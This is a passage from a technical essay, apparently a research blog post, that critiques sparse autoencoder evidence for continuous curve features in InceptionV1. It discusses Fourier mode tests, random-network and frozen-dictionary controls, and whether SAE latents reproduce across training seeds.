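Any response has a Fourier decomposition, even pure noise, so the higher modes could mean nothing. To test this, Fel and colleagues measured the curve response entering the block at 1,800 orientations. They kept its first mode, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total variance, and passed the result through the same trained block. They also ran the first mode alone. The table gives the percentage of variance in each mode.

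| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw curve response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null: first mode only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Null: first mode plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second and third modes are 470 and 314 times stronger in the real block than under the noise null. They come from InceptionV1, whose raw response contains proportionally more of them. The block is active at every orientation, so its output is a linear function of its input and can't add modes that the input lacks.

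Almost any smooth response would pass this test, though. The noise is independent at each orientation, and the orientations are 0.2 degrees apart, so its variance is spread thinly over about 900 modes. A response that changes gradually as the curve turns has most of its variance in the first few modes, whatever mechanism produces it. Passing the test therefore rules out noise but doesn't distinguish one continuous feature from a set of separate detectors.

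### What ten separate neurons would produce

If a set of neurons is tuned like those in the 2020 study *Curve Detectors*, their joint response also traces a closed loop, because each neuron returns to its starting value after the curve rotates a full turn. One can calculate the loop's Fourier modes and compare them with the measured ones.

Suppose that each neuron responds with a bell curve of width σ, now in radians. The share of variance in mode ω is then proportional to

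exp(−ω²σ²)

The spacing of the peaks doesn't matter, because moving a bell changes where its waves start but not how large they are. The earlier estimate from neuron 379 put σ between about 15 and 21 degrees. For those widths, the formula gives these percentages:

| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons, σ = 15° | 32 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
| Separate neurons, σ = 18° | 39 | 29 | 18 | 9 |
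| Separate neurons, σ = 21° | 46 | 30 | 16 | 6 |
| Raw curve response, measured | 44 | 26 | 17 | 7 |

At widths of 18 and 21 degrees, every figure is within five percentage points of the raw response. The width estimate comes from how far neuron 379's response extends, not from a fit to these modes. The agreement is rough because the estimate uses only one neuron and real tuning curves are not exact bell curves, but it leaves little that would require a shared unit to explain. Neurons with cosine tuning would produce only the first mode. The higher modes result from narrower tuning, which the 2020 team had already measured.

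In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post about the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun interpret the modes as symmetries that the model has learned, and say the second mode explains why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. But a strong second mode in the whole family is not a sign of 180-degree symmetry. In the bell-curve calculation with σ = 18 degrees, the second mode carries 29% of the variance even though a neuron's response to an upside-down curve is practically zero. A neuron that does repeat every 180 degrees has no first or third mode, but this only restates the repetition and doesn't explain it.

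### Whether sixteen dimensions are too many

The block's size is another reason for caution. Ten neurons span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block could contain all ten of their axes with six dimensions to spare. It would then respond at every orientation simply because at least one of the ten neurons always does.

Training also favours putting neighbouring detectors in the same block, even if the network treats them as separate. A curve halfway between two detectors' peaks excites both, which takes two of the *k* places if they are in different blocks but only one if they share a block. Jerpelea and Ananthram observed that blocks with spare dimensions can merge separate features. In their synthetic data, one three-dimensional block sometimes merged up to three unrelated linear features.

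The curve block must leave out some of the higher modes, because the first mode's share rises from 44% in the layer's raw response to 59% in the block. The missing part could come from the ten curve neurons or from other neurons that respond to the same drawings. Projecting each curve neuron's axis onto the block's subspace would help tell which. If all ten projections had a length close to 1, the block would contain essentially the whole span of the family.

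Training with smaller blocks would be another useful check. If the two dimensions of each mode carry equal variance, a three-dimensional block can hold at most 68% of the present block's response (all of the first mode and half of the second), so the curve family would have to split or lose detail. A block of six or eight dimensions could keep the family together but would be too small to contain ten independent axes.

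### The argument from description length

There is a general answer to the worry that a large enough block can absorb anything. A good description of activations should be short, and larger blocks add to its length. Fel and colleagues measure this length by treating the code as a message from which a receiver could rebuild an activation vector to a chosen accuracy. They add up the bits needed to name the active blocks, give their coordinates, correct the remaining error, and send the dictionary once for the whole dataset.

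Blocks save the most bits when specifying which latents are active. The number of bits needed to identify *k* active blocks out of *G* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. Choosing 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has four latents, identifying the same 32 latents individually out of 16,384 takes about 330 bits. But the message must include all four coordinates of every active block, even those close to zero. Grouping latents that are rarely needed together therefore wastes bits, as does making a block larger than its feature.

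The measurements, however, are from the final layer of DINOv3, not InceptionV1. With an allowed error of 20%, Grassmannian blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary width and level of sparsity. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. The advantage was less clear for the "vanilla" version, whose encoder and decoder have separate weights. Its best block size was one (a single direction), two or three, depending on the settings.

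Fel and colleagues also found that the DINOv3 blocks had an average stable rank of about three, even when 16 dimensions were available. Stable rank gives weak directions less weight than strong ones, so a block with a stable rank of three can still use more than three dimensions. None of this shows that 16 dimensions is the right size for curves in InceptionV1. Direct support for the curve result would require comparing the number of bits for that layer with the family in one block, in several smaller blocks and in single latents.

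Even if the single block gave a clearly shorter description, the other objection would remain, because description length depends only on the activation vectors. If ten separately tuned neurons and one continuous feature produce the same set of vectors, their shortest descriptions are the same. A short description would be a good reason for researchers to treat the family as one unit, whether or not the network does.

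### Reading from the feature or making it up

The claim that curve neurons "read off" a continuous feature is hard to take literally. A layer's neurons get their input from the previous layer, and the block's coordinates are weighted sums of those neurons' outputs, so the block depends on the neurons, not the reverse. The claim is true in a geometric sense, since each neuron's activation is the activation vector's coordinate along that neuron's axis. But this holds for every neuron in every layer, so it doesn't distinguish one continuous feature from a family of detectors.

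InceptionV1's weights give more direct evidence of how the network produces the curve family. Researchers worked out an algorithm from those weights and used it to build the curve neurons in *Curve Circuits* by hand. An account in terms of individual neurons is therefore enough to approximate the observed responses.

The ReLU also makes the particular axes of the ten neurons part of how the layer computes, and the block discards those axes. On this evidence, it is more accurate to say that the neurons make up the continuous feature than that they read from it.

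The next layer's filters take weighted sums of all the neurons, so they can respond to any direction in the block. Separate neurons could therefore produce the family while later layers treat it as one continuous quantity. *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* similarly distinguishes the shape that activations form from how features are read out of them, and connects this distinction with a long debate in neuroscience about whether "encoding" is the right metaphor for neural activity. A family used this way would also be close to the comparison Fel and colleagues make with the visual cortex, in which a coordinated group of neurons carries a feature.

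A continuous feature can also represent some orientations poorly. On the earlier bell-curve figures, the activation vector has a length of 0.86 midway between two neurons that peak 36 degrees apart, but only 0.19 midway between two that peak 72 degrees apart. Turning the curve by one degree moves the vector by 0.048 in the first case and 0.021 in the second. The signal would therefore be weaker and less precise in the wider gap, even though the loop is unbroken in both places. A block might stay active throughout, particularly for a curve drawn on an otherwise empty image, where few other blocks compete with it. Plotting the length of the block's code, and how fast its position changes, at each orientation would show how well the continuous feature covers the orientations that the ten neurons skip.

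## Whether the features come from the network, the images or the dictionary

The curve latents might reflect the curves in photographs, or the SAE itself, more than anything InceptionV1 learned. Both sides of the debate over whether there is one continuous curve feature or many separate detectors assume that the latents describe the network. Researchers can check this by training the SAE on the images themselves, training it on a network with random weights, or preventing it from learning its own dictionary. Nobody appears to have done any of these with InceptionV1's early layers, but results from other models give some idea of what to expect.

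### What sparse coding finds in photographs

When Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to small patches of natural photographs in 1996, the patterns it learned were mostly edges, each at a particular position and angle. They resemble the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex. The method used no labels, classification task or trained network. Most of conv2d0's neurons also detect edges or colour contrast, so an SAE that finds edge latents in that layer has found features that sparse coding would also learn from the pixels alone.

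Detecting curves requires another layer. Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2002), in *A Multi-Layer Sparse Coding Network Learns Contour Coding from Natural Images*, obtained contour units by adding a further sparse layer. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, used a similar approach and tested the units with drawn shapes. Their model was a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units that learns which patterns are common in its data, with an extra term in the loss that keeps each unit's average activity low. They trained it on 100,000 patches of 14×14 pixels, and its 400 units became edge detectors. They then trained a second layer on the outputs of the first. Some units in the second layer combined edges along one line, and others combined edges that meet at a corner or junction.

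Lee and colleagues tested the second-layer units with pairs of lines meeting at different angles, similar to images neuroscientists had shown to monkeys. About 17% of the units responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the neurons in the monkey study. Without the sparsity term, the figure was 2%. The same algorithm trained on handwritten digits learned pen strokes instead of edges. So the units depended on both the images and the sparsity term. Both are also present when an SAE is trained on a vision network, whether or not that network has learned anything.

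This makes the worry about curve latents reasonable but doesn't confirm it. Lee and colleagues found straight contours and corners in patches 14 pixels wide, whereas the curves that excite mixed3b's curve neurons have a radius of around 60 pixels. They also didn't test for a family of curve detectors that covers all orientations.

Even if an SAE trained directly on photographs finds curve latents, InceptionV1 may still have learned curve detectors, because a network trained on photographs should pick up their common patterns. The evidence for the ten curve neurons also doesn't depend on an SAE. The latents that fill the gaps between those neurons' orientations are more open to doubt, because the SAE is the only evidence that they are separate detectors.

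### Training on pixels or on the layer before

The obvious control is to train the same SAE on pixels, but it is hard to define an equivalent SAE for mixed3b. One value in the 5×5 branch can depend on a region of the image 91 pixels across. A colour patch of that size has 24,843 values, so a dictionary with eight latents per input value, like Gorton's for this branch, would need almost 200,000 latents. It would also need separate latents for the same curve at slightly different positions, because the SAE reads every pixel at a fixed place. InceptionV1 pools over neighbouring positions, so it tolerates small shifts. If an SAE on raw pixels found no curve latents, this might only show that one sparse layer is not enough to detect curves from pixels.

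A fairer control would use two stages, as Lee and colleagues did. The first stage would learn a sparse code for small image patches and pool its outputs over neighbouring positions. The second would train the SAE on those pooled outputs. This would be a reasonable test of whether curve features can arise from the images without InceptionV1's weights.

Training an SAE on the preceding layer, mixed3a, is easier and would show whether the gap latents depend on mixed3b at all. The 5×5 branch takes its input from a 5×5 window of mixed3a, or 6,400 values. If the SAE on mixed3a produced clean detectors at the same orientations, mixed3b would only be passing them on. Those detectors could still come from what InceptionV1 learned in its earlier layers, because mixed3a already has simple curve neurons.

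### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

A random network keeps the architecture and the images but removes everything learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on five variants of each model:

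- the trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights in each matrix
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding

The noise variant was meant to fail, because it doesn't represent a word consistently from one occurrence to the next. It scored near chance on a test of whether a language model can describe what each latent responds to. The other random variants often had scores and reconstruction errors close to the trained model's. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change these results in the two models where the researchers tried it.

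The paper's first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new one makes a narrower claim about the metrics. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between what SAEs find in trained models and in random ones. In the trained models, latents tended to fire on a wider variety of words in later layers, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Only the trained models had many latents that fired on varied words and were still easy to describe.

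Other comparisons also favour the trained network, though not on every measure. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs on language models, compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training. SAEs on the trained model did significantly better on most tests that use human labels, such as whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. They were only slightly ahead on automated descriptions, and the random model scored higher on one test of targeted interventions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports small similarities between the latents of trained and randomised models, and interprets them as a sign that SAEs pick up some features of the data even when the model's weights are random. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the share of latents that reappear across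 training runs fell sharply for a random GPT-2.

All of this concerns transformers that process text. No published study appears to have trained an SAE on an untrained convolutional network, so there is no direct evidence on how the control would turn out for InceptionV1.

### How random weights can preserve features

The result is less strange than it sounds, because random weights don't erase the structure of the input. Suppose the input vector *x* is a sparse sum of feature directions plus a little noise:

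*x* = *Dz* + noise

The columns of *D* are the directions and *z* is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

Multiplying by *W* changes each feature's direction but leaves the strengths *z* unchanged, so the output is still a sparse sum of the same features, and an SAE may be able to find them.

In conv2d0 the argument applies directly up to the ReLU. At each position, the layer takes 64 weighted sums of the 147 values in a patch of 7×7 pixels in three colours. If photographs are sparse sums of edges, those 64 sums are too, even with random filters. Later layers are harder to reason about, because each ReLU and pooling step discards information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that randomly initialised networks can still make broad families of input functions linearly readable, so we can't assume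 that curves are lost by mixed3b.

Heap and colleagues also considered whether a random network creates sparse structure of its own. They built artificial inputs from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions and passed them, along with a Gaussian noise control, through a small random network. SAEs could code the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise before the network, but the difference was much smaller afterwards. The random network seems to have made even the noise look somewhat sparse, so a sparse and accurate reconstruction is poor evidence of learned features. The researchers leave open whether their language models do more to preserve sparse structure from the input or to create it.

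Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Their explanation is that a rare word usually has a meaning of its own, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare. Images of curves may be more like text than chess in this respect, because a curve at a given orientation is both fairly rare at any one position and easy for a person to name. An SAE could therefore do well on an untrained InceptionV1, at least in the earliest layers.

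### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Even with a trained network, an SAE's good scores may owe little to the dictionary it learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of the SAE at random values and training the rest as usual. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary's directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to activate each one.
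- **Frozen encoder:** each latent reads a random weighted sum of the inputs, and training sets only its threshold and its direction in the dictionary.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The main experiments used a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The table gives scores, averaged over three runs, for one type of SAE with an average of 160 active latents. "One-latent detection" is how accurately the best single latent detects a labelled concept, where guessing gives 0.50. "Causal editing" measures whether swapping latents changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

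| SAE | Variance explained | One-latent detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

I think Korznikov and colleagues overstate such results when they say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. They pick the best baseline for each score, using the frozen decoder for detection and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on variance explained, detection and editing. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison had only three runs per side, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the baselines do equally well.

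Some of the close results also reflect the test more than the SAEs. On the language model Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and detected concepts at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. If a dictionary that reconstructs nothing can come that close, the editing score can't be used to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones at that layer. This supports the researchers' narrower conclusion that passing the usual tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

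### When the true features are known

The same paper includes a test on artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

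The next experiment made some features much rarer than others, as in real data. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three types of SAE recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

This is somewhat reassuring for curves in InceptionV1, because curves are common in photographs and the problem is easier: Gorton's dictionary had eight latents per neuron, while the artificial one had 32 per dimension. But Gorton used a ReLU SAE with a penalty on total activity, which isn't among the four types. The artificial features are also independent of each other and have one direction each, unlike a family of curves at neighbouring orientations.

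A trained dictionary can contain useful information even when it is far from perfect. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used the directions from a TopK SAE to start a slower method of dictionary learning. The score for recovering the underlying factors rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. With a random dictionary, the score started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Both starting points led to the same final score, so starting from the SAE saved time but did not improve the result.

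### Random dictionaries in vision models

Evidence from vision models is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with entirely random ones at four layers of CLIP's vision transformer, but only by showing the images that activate their latents. Some trained latents were clearly more coherent, while many in two of the four layers were ambiguous. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) makes a similar comparison in CLIP quantitatively. Scores based on matching latents to labelled concepts were clearly lower for an untrained SAE, but two other common scores hardly changed.

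*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares trained SAEs with SAEs whose decoders were frozen at random values, using vision encoders including SigLIP, which learns from images and captions. The trained SAEs reconstructed every layer more accurately and with fewer active latents. This doesn't establish that their individual latents are features, because an SAE can also improve reconstruction by dividing one continuous feature among many latents.

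The control can overturn a conclusion, as it did in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026). The paper used an SAE with 32,768 latents to detect a reproducible trace of fine-tuning in a language model. Replacing the SAE's encoder with random directions worked about equally well, so the paper stopped treating the trace as evidence about the trained latents. Only one random dictionary was tested, but that was enough to show that the detection didn't need a trained one.

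### Random directions in a small layer

These baselines would behave differently in mixed3b, because it is a much smaller space. In a dictionary of random directions with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 latents, the one nearest to any fixed direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. With the 96 neurons and 768 latents of Gorton's SAE, the similarity is about 0.31.

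This matters most for the soft-frozen decoder. A cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In mixed3b, the nearest random direction starts about 72 degrees from the target, so it could end up 35 degrees away, at a cosine of 0.82. A soft-frozen dictionary could therefore get fairly close to any single feature in the layer, and a good score for it wouldn't mean that random directions are good enough. The limit would have to be tighter, such as 0.95, which would allow a cosine of at most about 0.59 with the target.

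Freezing the decoder has a more basic problem for the curve latents, because a tuning curve plots a latent's activation, which depends only on the encoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control SAE whose dictionary directions have been shuffled among its latents. Doing this to Gorton's SAE would make the reconstructions useless but leave every radial plot unchanged. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline, since it tests whether random weighted sums of the neurons would also give clean curve detectors.

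Part of the answer follows from the bell-shaped tuning curves estimated earlier, with a width of 18 degrees. A random sum that includes the ten curve neurons will often peak near one of them, but rarely in the middle of a wide gap, where the sum of the two neighbouring bells dips. Negative weights help only a little, because subtracting the response of a neighbour 36 degrees away, at equal strength, shifts a neuron's peak only about 4 degrees in the opposite direction.

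If only the curve neurons responded to drawn curves, random directions would leave the wide gaps mostly empty. But the branch has 86 other neurons, including double-curve ones, and nobody has published how often random mixtures of all 96 peak in a gap. One could measure this without any training by drawing many thousands of random directions, setting each threshold so that the direction fires as often as a typical curve latent, running the drawn curves through the network and counting the clean peaks in each gap. The trained SAE's gap latents would be more impressive if they made up a much larger share of its dictionary than directions that peak in gaps did of the random set.

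### A proposed test for the curve latents

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of curve latents from InceptionV1, from the same architecture with random weights, and from pixels.

The SAE on the trained network would repeat Gorton's, with 768 latents on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. For the random network, one would redraw each layer's weights with the mean and variance of the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that such models resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialisation did, probably because the sizes of the weights matter. One would also adjust the biases so that neurons fire about as often as in the trained network, since a nearly silent layer would fail simply for lack of activity. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) took a similar precaution by re-estimating the normalisation of its random network on training patches,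 and also checked that the choice of random draw didn't drive the results. For pixels, one would use the two-stage version on an image region as large as the one mixed3b receives.

Since values of λ aren't comparable between the three SAEs, it would be better to match their average number of active latents and report the variance explained. Each SAE would then get the drawn curves of the 2020 study, and a rule fixed in advance would decide which latents count as curve detectors. A reasonable rule would require:

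1. one peak as the curve turns through 360 degrees, with the response falling by at least half within 45 degrees on either side
2. a weaker response to straight lines and sharp corners than to curves
3. nearly the same preferred orientation when the curve's colour, filling or radius changes
4. a response to drawn curves that is strong compared with the latent's strongest responses to photographs

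The third condition is the visual equivalent of the difference Heap and colleagues found between trained and random models. A random network might well give latents that respond most to one particular drawing of a curve, just as random language models gave latents for a single word. The 2020 team found that colour and filling made little difference to how InceptionV1's curve neurons responded, and that consistency is harder to get by chance. The fourth condition replaces the scale of standard deviations because any rarely active latent looks strong on it.

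| Where clean curve latents appear | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Trained network only | InceptionV1's training produced the curve representation. |
| Trained network and pixels | Curves are a sparse pattern in photographs. The trained layer keeps them in a form that random weights don't. |
| Trained and random networks | The architecture is enough, with almost any weights. The plots are not evidence of learning. |
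| All three | Images and the sparsity objective are enough. The plots are not evidence of learning. |

The results would probably be a matter of degree. If 5% of latents pass in the trained network and 0.5% in ten random ones, most of the curve latents depend on the network's training. If the figures are 5% and 4%, the SAE would have found nearly as many without that training. A researcher should also apply the rule to the random networks' neurons. If few neurons pass but many latents do, the SAE has extracted curves that the networks did not learn.

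One could also keep the trained network but train the SAE on ImageNet photographs after removing all positions with visible curves, then test it on drawn curves as before. Heap and colleagues did something comparable when they fed noise into trained language models. If latents still filled the gaps, their tuning could not come from curves in the SAE's training data. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because training does not push an SAE to form latents for patterns that it never receives.

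Even the most favourable row of the table would not settle whether the SAE adds anything in the gaps. Training produced the ten curve neurons, so a random network presumably lacks both them and the continuous loop they form. If the gap latents are only slices of that loop, they should also appear only in the trained network. The three-way test can show that InceptionV1 learned to represent curves, which the work on its neurons already makes likely. The comparison with random directions is a better test of what the SAE adds, as is checking whether simulated neurons with the same ten peaks also yield gap latents.

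## Whether the same features return when the dictionary is retrained

An SAE starts from random weights, so retraining it with a different random seed is a simple check on its latents. A second run should produce the same latent for curves at a certain orientation if the activation vectors of mixed3b favour it, but will probably produce something else if the latent depends on the initial weights.

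Gorton doesn't report checking whether the new curve detectors return when the dictionary is retrained. Weaker evidence that curve latents return comes from an SAE that Gorton also trained on all 480 neurons of mixed3b. The latents most concentrated in the 5×5 branch were still disproportionately curve detectors, but this doesn't show whether the new detectors returned at the same orientations.

Artefacts can also return. For example, a latent that merges two features that often occur together lowers the sparsity penalty in every run. Runs can also agree because they share an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the language model Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped other researchers match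 latents between layers.

A feature can be real and still not return when the dictionary is retrained. Suppose a layer has 1,000 equally common features and the dictionary has room for 500. If each run learns a random 500, two runs would share about half their latents, even though every latent in both is a real feature. Different runs may also divide a continuous feature at different points.

### Matching latents between runs

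Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents. Researchers usually measure the cosine similarity between the paired latents' directions and report the share of latents whose similarity is above a threshold, often 0.7. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one to maximize the average similarity. A simpler rule pairs each latent with the nearest one in the other dictionary, even if several latents then share a partner.

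The two rules give nearly the same result on language models. They could differ in mixed3b, where Michaud and colleagues found many latents with nearly identical directions. If one run has three copies of a curve latent and the other has one, the simpler rule counts all three as repeated, while the Hungarian algorithm counts only one.

A threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. This is far stricter than chance, which gives a best match of only about 0.31 in the 5×5 branch, but it is too lenient for neighbouring curves. A gap latent that points halfway between the axes of two curve neurons has a similarity of 0.71 with each axis, so the simpler rule would count it as repeated in a run that has only copies of those two neurons. On the earlier bell-curve figures, with evenly spaced neurons, the activation vectors for two curves 21 degrees apart also have a similarity of about 0.7.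 For this family, one should compare the orientations at which latents peak.

### Results from language models

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

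Many of the unmatched latents were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only about 0.10. Such a latent may well be a real feature that the other run missed.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reports that SAE training was robust to a change of seed, although it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that this work used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty. In their own tests, ReLU SAEs of this kind agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Agreement fell when they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training.

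*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a more detailed picture, based on 96 TopK SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. For each latent in one run, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. Most latents returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The researchers also compared types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents:

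| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents returning in at least 95% of runs | Latents returning in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with activity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

The second and third rows explain almost the same share of the variance, yet the ReLU SAE is clearly more stable, so weaker reconstruction alone doesn't explain its stability. This is encouraging for the curve latents, because Gorton's SAE for mixed3b was of the same type and much narrower. These results suggest that most of its latents would probably return if it were retrained, at least by the 0.7 standard.

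The latents that did not return mattered less to the reconstruction. They fired on about 0.18% of tokens (words and word fragments), compared with 0.44% for those that returned. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable latents, even when four times as many were removed. More training helped, but after 10 billion tokens of text, about 8% of latents still returned in almost no other run.

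However, the unstable latents of different runs spanned much the same subspace, as Bhalla and colleagues would expect. The effective dimension of this subspace was about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The subspace is therefore too large to be a single small family like the curves, though it could contain many such families.

### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

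The problem also affects vision models. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained several kinds of dictionary on ImageNet activations from networks including DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They repeated each run four times and changed only the seed. Their measure is the average similarity over all one-to-one pairs, not the share above a threshold. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 latents:

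| Dictionary | Average similarity between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| SAE with activity penalty | 0.71 | 84% |
| Convex NMF, an older factorisation method | 0.93 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89% |

Fel and colleagues take an average similarity near 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts remain and perpendicular ones replace the rest. The average would also be near 0.5 if every latent had a partner with a similarity of 0.54, but then no latent would pass a threshold of 0.7.

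The archetypal SAE in the last row is their remedy. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including where there are no data. An archetypal one builds its dictionary *D* from real activations:

*D* = *WC* + Λ

The rows of *C* are 32,000 representative activation vectors, which are the centres of clusters the researchers found in the data. The weights in each row of *W* are never negative and add up to 1, so each direction is a weighted average of these centres. The correction Λ lets a direction move a limited distance away from that average. Without this correction, the SAE reconstructs the data less well, because the centres don't include the most extreme activations.

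The gain in stability is large, with almost no loss of accuracy, but some of it may come from how the runs were set up. In the published pseudocode, *C* is fixed and each latent starts at one of the centres. If all four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary, much like the SAEs in Gemma Scope.

This matters for curves because clustering also cuts a continuous loop into pieces, and the cuts can fall in arbitrary places. Several archetypal SAEs anchored to the same centres could therefore return the same curve latents even if those latents are not separate detectors. A test on mixed3b would need to repeat the clustering from a new random start for each run.

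There is some evidence that the anchored directions are also better. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of artificial images, each image a collage of four objects, and checked how accurately the best single latent detected each object. With activations from ResNet50, a convolutional network, relaxed archetypal SAEs averaged 96% and TopK SAEs 82%. But detecting whole objects from activations pooled over the image is very different from detecting the orientation of a curve at one position in an early layer.

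### Splitting and absorption

Two SAEs can also disagree because their settings differ. When researchers widen a dictionary, one latent is often replaced by several more specific ones, which is known as feature splitting. For example, a narrow dictionary for mixed3b might have a single latent for boundaries between objects, while a wider one might have separate latents for boundaries with fur, fine texture or a change of colour. Both dictionaries could accurately describe the same activity at different levels of detail.

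After a feature splits, the general latent can fail to activate on some inputs that fit it. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption in 2024. Paulo and Belrose illustrate it with a latent for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. Gorton's latent 95, a generic boundary latent, and the fur-boundary latent beside it could be related in the same way.

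The usual measure can easily overlook absorption. Suppose *B* and *F* are perpendicular unit vectors, where *B* represents a boundary and *F* represents whatever fur adds to it. A plain boundary then gives the vector *B*, and a fur boundary gives *B* + *F*. Suppose one run learns the directions *B* and *F*, so both latents fire at a fur boundary. Another run learns *B* and the diagonal (*B* + *F*)/√2, so only the second latent fires there. Both runs reconstruct every boundary perfectly.

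| | Boundary latent | Fur latent |
|---|---|---|
| First run, fires at | all boundaries | fur boundaries |
| Second run, fires at | boundaries without fur | fur boundaries |
| Similarity of dictionary directions | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Similarity of encoder weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The boundary latent's encoder differs between runs because, in the second run, it must subtract *F* to keep the latent inactive at fur boundaries. Every similarity in the table is above 0.7, so both latents would count as shared even under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, although only the first run's boundary latent responds to fur boundaries. Comparing which images activate each latent would reveal this difference.

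Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the disagreement between seeds. Absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, but both changes made their runs agree more.

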